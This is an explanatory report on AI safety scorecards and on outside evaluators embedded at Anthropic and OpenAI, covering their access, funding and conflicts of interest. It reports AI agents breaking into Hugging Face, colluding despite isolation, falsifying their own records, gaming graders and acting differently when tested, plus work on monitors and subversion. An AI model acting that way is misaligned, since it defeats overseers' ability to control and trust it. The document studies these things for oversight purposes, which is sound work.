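These two indicators probably have little effect on the scores. If all ten indicators counted equally, each would add at most 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points, to a company's overall score, and the two together about 0.14. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27, but Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba didn't, and that Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, so Z.ai may owe its fifth place to these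 two indicators.

The institute's views probably matter more in the existential safety domain, where six companies got an F and nobody did better than a D+. The institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this subject. If someone who thinks the danger is remote leaves the domain out, the average of Anthropic's grades rises from 2.55 to 2.80, a B-, and the order of the top four stays the same. The institute's opinions therefore lower the grades but have little effect on who comes first.

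Academic graders can also have conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the Transparency Index, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Google scored higher than OpenAI and Meta, which could make readers suspect bias. Wan and colleagues disclosed his job, said the scores were final before he started, and had another member of the team review his work.

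### Writing to the indicators

Any company can read the indicators and work on whatever earns the most points. The Future of Life Institute encourages this by advising each company how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Whether this is good depends on the indicator. If a company starts paying outsiders to find flaws in its models just to get a better grade, for example, it still learns about the flaws.

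SaferAI's ratings are more open to abuse because they cover only written commitments. A company with a median score could in theory triple its score by copying the best passages from its competitors' frameworks, without hiring anyone or running new tests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not match what a company does. False promises carry some risk, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

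Effort affects scores in the Transparency Index. Companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them at length with the researchers did considerably better. In response to uninformative answers, the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025, which made the scores more meaningful but harder to compare with earlier years.

All five Frontier Model Forum members in the Transparency Index finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, a scorecard may give the worst companies a reason to catch up but give the best ones little reason to improve.

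### Whether grades change what companies do

The Transparency Index provides the clearest evidence that outside scores can lead developers to disclose more. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. Some also set up internal procedures for answering the researchers' questions. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in about seven months, partly because the new method gave companies an easy way to disclose information.

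The average score fell to 41 in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM. Stricter indicators explain some of the fall in scores, but not all of it. Even AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer among the three highest scorers in 2025, stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, which it had disclosed in 2024.

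The evidence that the AI Safety Index influences companies is weaker. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told Kulp that companies had made some improvements, such as Google becoming more open about its whistleblower policy. He later told Axios that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies. Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying so, and neither article includes confirmation from a company. More companies answer the survey now than at first, which suggests they care about the result, but answering a survey is a small change.

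New laws make it harder to tell what the grades achieved. Five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and Meta rose to fourth place partly because of its new framework. Meta might have wanted a better grade, but it also had to satisfy regulators.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition to a B- in summer 2026, even though the company had withdrawn its promise to pause. One reviewer said the withdrawal had undermined frameworks across the industry. Reviewers liked the detailed thresholds in Anthropic's framework and its provision for outside reviews, and they may have thought these outweighed the lost promise. Even so, a company considering dropping a similar commitment would have learned that it could do so and still get a better grade.

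## How evaluators work inside the companies

Scorecards rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model or read internal records needs the company's cooperation, and the company usually sets conditions. For several years, AI companies have given outsiders early access to models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let a few evaluators work in their offices.

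### What the evaluators look for

Five organisations do much of this work, and they look for different things.

METR measures how well models carry out long tasks without help. It also looks for misbehaviour during training and tests whether a company's monitoring would catch it.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming and helped OpenAI design its 2025 tests for it. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints (versions saved during development).

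SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology, because a model that is good at laboratory work might help somebody make a biological weapon. Transluce, also a nonprofit, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and builds software for analysing what AI agents have done. Goodfire works on interpretability, which means studying the computations inside a model as well as its answers.

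SecureBio could find that a model knows too little about viruses to be dangerous, while Apollo finds that the same model lies about its work.

Evaluators also face models that recognise tests and behave differently in them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint work with OpenAI that showed this. In another joint project, the researchers found that as reward-based training continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed to want over what the user had asked for. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

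A good reason to let evaluators inside a company is that only the company has records of the ordinary work a model does for its staff. A model doing that work has less reason to think it is being tested.

### From notice to publication

Pre-release testing begins when the company tells an evaluator that a model is coming. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before the public release.

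The company then provides access, sometimes to several versions of the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. Evaluators can start sooner on an early checkpoint, but the company may change the model afterwards. A final candidate is closer to what customers will use but may be ready only a few days before launch.

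The company and the evaluator also agree on what to test. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work alone, whether it schemed or deceived people, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could hack. OpenAI describes such tests as open-ended, because the outside teams use their own methods, and uses them to supplement the tests its safety framework requires.

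Evaluators handle confidential material, so the company may control what they publish. Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Those at the two higher levels see more and don't need permission. Anthropic could therefore keep an unfavourable finding from SecureBio about a Claude model private.

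SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how little time an evaluator may get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, then received only four business days, or six calendar days. NPR found these details in SecureBio's disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions in which evaluators work. According to that standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

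To see what the lost time can mean, suppose a biologist can check 25 of a model's answers a day, and that 1% of the answers would be dangerously useful to an attacker. In four days the biologist checks 100 answers and has a 63% chance of finding at least one dangerous one. In 20 days the biologist checks 500, and the chance is over 99%. (These numbers are made up. Automatic grading can be much faster, but somebody still has to make sure that the grader is right.)

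The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes a standard called AEF-1. An evaluator that adopts it answers questions about the conditions of the evaluation and its own conflicts of interest. SecureBio's answers let anyone compare the time OpenAI had promised with the time it gave and the time the standard recommends. Without this disclosure, a reader of the results might have assumed that SecureBio had as long as it needed.

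However, AEF-1 can't make a company give evaluators more time. An evaluator that thinks four days is too short can refuse the work, but the company may then launch the model without that evaluator's testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". If the leading evaluators all refused to work below a minimum, companies would find it harder to claim that outsiders had tested their models. But each evaluator would still be tempted to accept a worse deal to get early access.

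Outside testers can also cause problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that configuration mistakes by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies therefore have some legitimate reasons to control who tests their models and how, though the same controls can protect them from criticism.

### Six days inside OpenAI

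After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked outside evaluators to help work out what had happened, which they had to reconstruct from company records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site at the end of July. They asked how the company had compiled its data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report to the company, they said the records were incomplete, so OpenAI gave them a fuller set on a third visit, on 15 and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August.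 They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

The extra visits improved the review. For example, one recurring name in the agents' messages had looked like a label for a project phase. The investigators learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. If the review had ended after two days, as planned, they might have published the mistake.

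The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. To read all the transcripts in their six days on site, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day, and every transcript was extremely long. They gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

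The investigators still established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how an automatic program would score the agents' test, and less at stealing the answers. This matters because an agent that attacks an outside company to improve its test score calls for different remedies from one that someone told to attack.

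The records left out a small part of the agents' activity. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. The investigators also didn't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

OpenAI had set the scope, which covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem. OpenAI also published its own report on the incident, which the outside reviewers didn't see beforehand and weren't asked to check. The review therefore gives a fairly good account of what the agents did, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI had been careless or had done enough afterwards.

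OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators gave the company more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they pointed out in the text.

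Wijk and colleagues also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they openly say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their reported findings are probably credible, but the tone may be less critical than it would have been if they hadn't needed OpenAI's goodwill.

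According to The Decoder, METR has since said that to fully investigate the causes of such an incident, investigators would search the training data for similar behaviour, to see how often it had happened during training. To be more thorough, they would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. This would require far more access than reading transcripts of one incident.

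### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluation is meant to give outsiders this kind of access before something goes wrong. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to it, and the company named Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, provides the team. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products to businesses.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff got company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

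UA.News reported in October that METR is the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. A few weeks earlier, NPR had reported that Accenture's evaluators would also have employee-like access. Accenture may therefore have somewhat less access than "employee-like" suggests.

Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help criminals, and some, such as how much computing power the company uses, could help competitors. Evaluators can look at this information and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models, including how such tests can go wrong, and to own no shares in the company they assess.

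It has compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is a bit generous to Anthropic, because METR is there by Anthropic's agreement. Bank inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave because it dislikes their conclusions.

The first big test of these arrangements was a report METR published on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. The subject matters because some people fear that AI systems will soon be able to build more powerful successors with little human help. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help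 other developers move faster.

In October, the categories of information that Anthropic could remove had sounded narrow: customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. For the November report, however, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR may have agreed to separate terms for this assessment. Outsiders got the report's conclusions without much of the supporting evidence.

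That makes the report less useful, because METR says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had removed important evidence, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know they are relying on METR's judgement.

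Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this kind of problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgements whose basis is hidden. But if Anthropic had published everything, a competitor might have learned how to speed up its own research, which could be dangerous. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement over how much evidence a company can safely publish unless they see the evidence.

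### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

A team of six from Apollo will spend four months looking for subversion, which here means a model secretly trying to defeat the methods its developer uses to align or control it. Apollo will examine four claims:

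- OpenAI's training didn't reward subversion.
- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is hard to prove, though one clear counterexample would disprove it. If Apollo checked 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempts, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of all such records contains an attempt. If OpenAI's models had produced a million records, there could still have been nearly 1,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt it saw, which is doubtful if the model was trying to hide it.

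METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for good results), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It will be able to test checkpoints from the run and read the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second test of the company's monitoring systems.

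Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's tests. If a test for deception misses most deception, a good score on it means very little. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which its staff review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can also run some of their own tests on the models they have access to. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

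Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyse models' internal workings during training and help find and fix faults. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire would be supplementing OpenAI's expertise more than confirming its claims. The work could well make the models safer, but it should not count as an independent check on the company.

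### How the terms compare

The agreements differ in how much the evaluators can see and what they can say afterwards.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
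| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free to talk to pre-approved staff; must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | Only researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can remove | Customer data, privileged information and some model details; for the November report, anything non-public | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
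| Publication | No prior approval needed | Two reports; restrictions on what staff say in conversation | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR can say what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal | Apollo can explain how removals limit its conclusions | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, then to a board committee |

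*Main terms announced in October and November 2026.*

Transluce's restriction on internal models could keep the public from learning about serious problems. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. If Transluce found that a similar model was deceiving its testers, it could not publish the result. It would tell the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee could then put pressure on OpenAI's managers.

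Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If an engineer says that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week, for example, the proof could be a gap in the system's logs. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks by its staff. It also lets the company keep a true but embarrassing statement out of the report if Apollo cannot prove it independently. Apollo can still say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

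All three evaluators can tell readers when restrictions have seriously affected their work. Transluce has also promised to list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and to report its working conditions under AEF-1. Without these disclosures, readers could not tell a company that refused access from one that had nothing to hide.

Transluce can also take disputes further than evaluators usually could in the past. If its contact at OpenAI rejects a request, it can appeal to the company's executives and the board committee, and if that isn't enough, it can go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so no one outside the organisation decides the dispute.

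### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman had said evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics soon pointed out that the November agreements give them much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also said none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages.

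Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they examined. It noted that METR had proposed a broader study in October. METR thought outside investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the October proposal.

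OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list and ask the company for formal statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

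The critics are right about the terms. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no reason to understate what OpenAI gave it. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the less demanding White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

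The effect of the missing access is harder to judge. Assessors can check whether a test detects deception without reading everybody's messages, which would include a lot of private and commercial information. But Slack messages might show that a manager had overruled a safety researcher's objection to a release. OpenAI's assessors would probably not learn of this under their current terms, while METR's team at Anthropic has a better chance of discovering a similar case there.

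Limited access is still much better than none. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it should start with small projects and expand them once both sides have learned how to work together. The planned assessment with Transluce in 2027 will be a fairly good test of whether OpenAI intends to expand them.

### Why the findings don't produce a ranking

Evaluators work inside two of the leading developers, but that does not make it easy to say which one is safer. METR's November report on Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's first embedded assessment at OpenAI is about misbehaviour during one training run. Because the two address different questions, they would not be comparable even if METR published both in full.

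Outside evaluators cover some developers much more than others. METR lists 12 assessments done in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and late September 2026, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. None of them covers Google, Meta or xAI, although xAI has given METR access to its models.

Giving evaluators better access also makes a company look worse, because they find more of its faults. Suppose company A has ten serious faults and its evaluators have enough access to find and publish eight, while company B has 20 and its evaluators find and publish only five. A ranking by number of published faults would put B first, though it has twice as many faults as A. Companies would soon notice that they could improve their rank by giving evaluators less access.

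The time evaluators get also affects what they find. SecureBio had four business days with Astra. If it had 20 with a competitor's model and found more to worry about, the difference might come entirely from the extra 16 days. AEF-1 disclosures help readers see that the conditions differed, but they don't show what the result would have been under equal conditions.

METR has now tested the monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which comes closer to a fair comparison. To compare them fairly, its testers would still need similar amounts of time and similar knowledge of each system. They would also have to allow for differences in what each company's agents do, since an agent that only edits code is easier to monitor than one that can use the internet.

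Another obstacle, Cotra points out, is that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a model has good aims or has just learned to do well on those tests. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that evaluators could clearly confirm or refute. If one company claimed that its models had never attempted subversion, and another that its monitoring would catch most attempts, an evaluator could confirm both claims and still not know which company was safer.

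## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside them, and Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. Under the developer-pays model, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. Companies in other industries have bought financial audits, credit ratings and pollution inspections this way for decades, so we have good evidence about how it affects the findings.

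### How honest evaluators can produce lenient findings

This model can favour the developer even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators all agree that a company's safeguards deserve 65 out of 100, but set different pass marks: 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. If the evaluator were picked at random, the company would have a 40% chance of passing, but if the company picks and knows roughly how strict each one is, it can choose one that will pass it.

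Dropping evaluators has a similar effect over time. Suppose half the evaluators in a market are strict and half are lenient, and that each year 25% of the strict ones and 5% of the lenient ones lose their clients and close. After five years, 77% of those left would be lenient, even though none had changed its standards.

An evaluator's judgement may also shift without the evaluator noticing. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore describe an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Although no money was at stake, auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for somebody else. Much of AI evaluation is at least as ambiguous, since testers often have to decide whether a model that did something harmful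 was deceiving them or just confused.

The developer also controls access. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI could therefore keep out a particular critic without dropping the organisation.

Other business between the evaluator and the developer makes this worse. If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from testing a developer's models and $20 million from consulting for it, a harsh report puts $22 million at risk.

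### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

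In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). When the engineers checked, they found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. Some auditing firms worked in both systems and were more honest in the new one, so the difference didn't come from hiring better people. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The regulator later adopted random assignment across the state.

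AI evaluators probably respond to the same incentives, but I would not expect an effect of this size.

The false readings in Gujarat were fraud by little-known firms, in reports that the public seldom saw. AI evaluators publish under their own names and need other researchers to trust them, so few would invent a result. But they have more room for lenient judgement, because it is harder to check whether a model is deceptive than to measure a chimney's emissions again.

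The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show whether central payment would have worked without random assignment and re-checks. This matters for AI because central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Random assignment would be harder, since AI has few qualified evaluators and a developer can turn any of them away, whereas Gujarat had plenty of auditors and the plants had to accept the one they were given.

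### When credit-rating agencies changed who paid

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between those dates to measure the effect on ratings in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012).

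"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of about 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that brought in larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, for which higher ratings would have been most profitable.

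This wasn't a randomised experiment, and S&P may have changed other things in 1974. The higher ratings also weren't necessarily wrong. But later research also suggests that it matters who pays. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, another agency paid by issuers, gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014), Han Xia found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, started rating the same company.

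If AI evaluation works the same way, adding more evaluators that developers pay could make findings more lenient, and even one evaluator funded by someone else could make the others more careful.

AI evaluators may be under more pressure to please their clients than rating agencies are. An agency with 1,000 equally large clients loses 0.1% of its income if one leaves, while an evaluator with five loses 20%. Defaults also eventually expose bad ratings, whereas a developer with poor safeguards may go years without a serious accident.

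### Enron and the reform of auditing

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

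Enron provided only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm as a whole could easily have afforded to lose the account, but the partners who handled it had much more at stake.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. American public companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now has to choose and oversee the auditor. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a top finance job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and gets most of its money from compulsory fees on public companies.

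The inspections seem to improve audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some working in countries that let the board's inspectors in and others in countries that didn't. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

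AI developers could copy some of these rules quickly. A developer's independent directors could choose the evaluator, and the developer could agree not to buy anything else from that evaluator. Inspections would be harder to copy, because financial inspectors can check an audit against detailed accounting and auditing standards, and AI evaluation has no standards as developed.

### METR's donors and its free access

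Among AI evaluators, METR has some of the strictest funding rules. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from the British government's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

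METR does accept free use of developers' models, but this probably matters less than it seems to. The $400,000 of credits used in the Hugging Face investigation came to less than 1% of the new commitments, so METR could have paid for them itself.

Whoever funds METR, only a developer can give it access to that company's unreleased models and internal records, so even an unpaid evaluator receives something valuable from the company it assesses. Access improves the evaluator's research, increases its influence, and probably helps it attract donors. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, for example, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

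METR's early work shows how weak an evaluator's position can be. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe its work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR did the work under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it had found.

Criticism doesn't always cost an evaluator its access, however. Five months after METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey, Anthropic gave it more access than before.

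### Personal ties and donors' investments

Evaluators and developers often know each other well. METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure and answers no. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

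Those rules would be hard to apply in such a small field, since many of the people who understand advanced models have worked at the companies that build them. It would be more useful for evaluators to disclose in each report whether its writers had close ties to the company, so that readers could at least take those ties into account.

Some critics also object to METR's donors. The writer Kevin Bass alleges that METR ultimately depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation owns Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the allegation without checking it. METR's incomplete list of supporters doesn't name Moskovitz or his foundation. Forbes estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the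 shares. Even if Moskovitz's money reached METR, that wouldn't show that it had influenced METR's findings, but a donor whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price is not neutral about the company.

AVERI has a looser policy on donations than METR. It is a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing and works on standards for it, but doesn't carry out audits. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Its donors include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and current and former employees of AI companies, though not executives. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, said these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. They may also own shares in companies that AVERI's standards would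 affect. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes its own standards, so it could gain business if audits became common.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI pay for

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of work. That figure isn't necessarily what Anthropic will pay Accenture in fees.

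The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The companies also planned to sell a joint product built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called Accenture's use of Claude Code Anthropic's largest deployment ever. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, the finding could hurt their colleagues' sales.

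Accenture has reason to be careful, because a scandal could cost it far more than it earns from Anthropic. It had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its subsidiary Faculty already tests models for other leading developers. But Andersen also stood to lose far more from a scandal than it earned from Enron, and that did not prevent one.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), no payment depends on the results, but an evaluator may still hope that a favorable report will lead to another contract. Published extracts from OpenAI's contracts show that they required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated their terms as confidential. The embedded agreements of November 2026 have different rules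 on publication.

### The evaluators' open letter

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, was among those who signed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes three minimum conditions:

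- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with them.
- No payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

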